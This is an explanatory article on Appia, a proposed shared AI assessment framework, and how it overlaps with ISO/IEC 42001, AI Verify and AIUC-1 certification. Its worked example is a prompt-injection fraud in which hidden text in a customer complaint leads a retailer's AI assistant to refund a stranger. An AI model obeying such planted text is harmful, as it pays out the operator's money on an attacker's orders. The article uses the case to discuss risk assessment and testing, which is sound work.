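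More schemes may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals in the United States alone. Lawmakers could save companies some work by using existing criteria, but they may prefer to write their own.

### Is Appia another governance framework?

Appia answers this question in its FAQ with a flat "No", on the grounds that it adds no new rules.

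The founders have described the project less carefully. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Jim Zemlin called it a "common assessment framework", and Nathalie Beslay of Naaia spoke of "one modular framework of trust". Amanda Storey of Google said the company was joining to help develop "global AI safety standards". An assessment framework sets out how an assessor should check a requirement, whereas a governance framework sets out what a company should do. But the name of Appia's Requirements and Guidance layer suggests it will do some of both.

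One way to test each specification is to ask whether a company could fully meet the original standard or law and still fail the Appia criterion. If so, Appia has added a rule. By this test, a criterion that only requires proof of something ISO/IEC 42001 already requires would support Appia's claim that it adds no rules, while one that set a selection ratio of 0.8 where the source gives no number would contradict it.

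Appia probably has to add some rules of this kind. Many existing requirements are hard to check because they leave difficult choices open, and someone has to make those choices before assessors can agree, as with the bias criterion. The claim would be more accurate if each specification marked which parts came from an existing source and which parts the members had added.

Dawson makes a more modest case for Appia, arguing that many frameworks describe outcomes or controls but fewer offer criteria that are assessable, modular and reusable across the value chain. Some assessable criteria do exist. AIUC has some for agents, and the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* offers certification against ethical criteria for AI systems. But these schemes mostly lack an agreed way for a retailer to reuse a model maker's results, so this evidence pass-through is Appia's best claim to be different.

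### One risk under several schemes

The overlap would be in risk management. Suppose the retailer wants to deal with the fraud described earlier, in which hidden text in a complaint tricks the assistant into paying a refund to a stranger.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer would need a process for identifying, assessing and treating AI risks like this one. The auditor would check that the process worked and that someone was responsible for it. The retailer would set its own criteria for acceptable risk. It could rate the fraud as a low risk, and the auditor would mainly look at how the retailer reached that rating.

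AI Verify could help the retailer record its procedures and test the assistant. An AIUC-1 assessment could include attacks of this kind on the integrator's product, and the results would be more informative than the retailer's own rating. A government institute might study the same weakness in the underlying model, but it probably wouldn't test this retailer's refund policy.

| Question about the refund fraud | Where a company could already turn | What Appia could add |
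|---|---|---|
| Has the retailer identified the risk and made someone responsible? | ISO/IEC 42001 | Very little |
| How often does hidden text fool the assistant? | AIUC-1, or tests with AI Verify's tools | A fixed way to run the test and report the result |
| Who must limit the damage if it does? | The contracts between the companies | Separate criteria for the model maker, integrator and retailer |
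| Does the model maker's result apply to the retailer's version? | Mostly the retailer's own enquiries | Shared names, test conditions and rules for new tests |

The retailer could estimate its expected loss the way an insurer does, but it doesn't have all the figures. It would need the model's failure rate from the model maker and any cap on automatic refunds from the integrator.

An Appia specification that required both companies to report these figures would provide something the other schemes generally don't. A module that required the retailer to keep another list of its risks would only repeat the ISO/IEC 42001 audit and add to fragmentation. When Appia launched, Pepijn van der Laan of Nemko Digital said organisations were struggling with fragmentation across "frameworks, controls, and interpretations".

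### Would one scheme accept another's results?

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known agreement between Appia and any of these schemes to accept one another's results. A detailed agreement would have been difficult because Appia had not published a specification to compare with the other schemes' criteria.

In July 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance gave AIUC-1 certification limited recognition in its STAR Registry, a public list that buyers use to look up the security and privacy controls of cloud and AI services. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that companies already in the registry can add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries. This makes the certificate easier to find, but companies must still meet the registry's own requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance also helped to develop AIUC-1, according to Sensiba, so its recognition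 isn't entirely independent.

Some organisations have published "crosswalks", which show where the requirements of two frameworks match. AI Verify, for example, has one with NIST's risk framework. A company can use a crosswalk to see which documents it may be able to reuse, but no assessor has to accept them.

Under the accreditation system behind ISO/IEC 42001, accreditation bodies that sign Global ACI's recognition arrangement accept one another's work, so a certificate issued in one country can also count in another. But the arrangement covers only certifiers working to the same standard, so it doesn't make a certificate for a management system equivalent to a test of an AI agent.

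Appia could most easily start with the criteria about procedures. A scheme's rules could list the criteria that a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate satisfies, provided the certificate covers the right service. If a risk module had ten criteria and the certificate satisfied four, the assessor would check only the other six. Test results would be harder to accept, because the assessor would also have to compare versions, settings and numbers of attempts. AIUC or a government institute would need to share those details, usually with the agreement of the company that owned the system.
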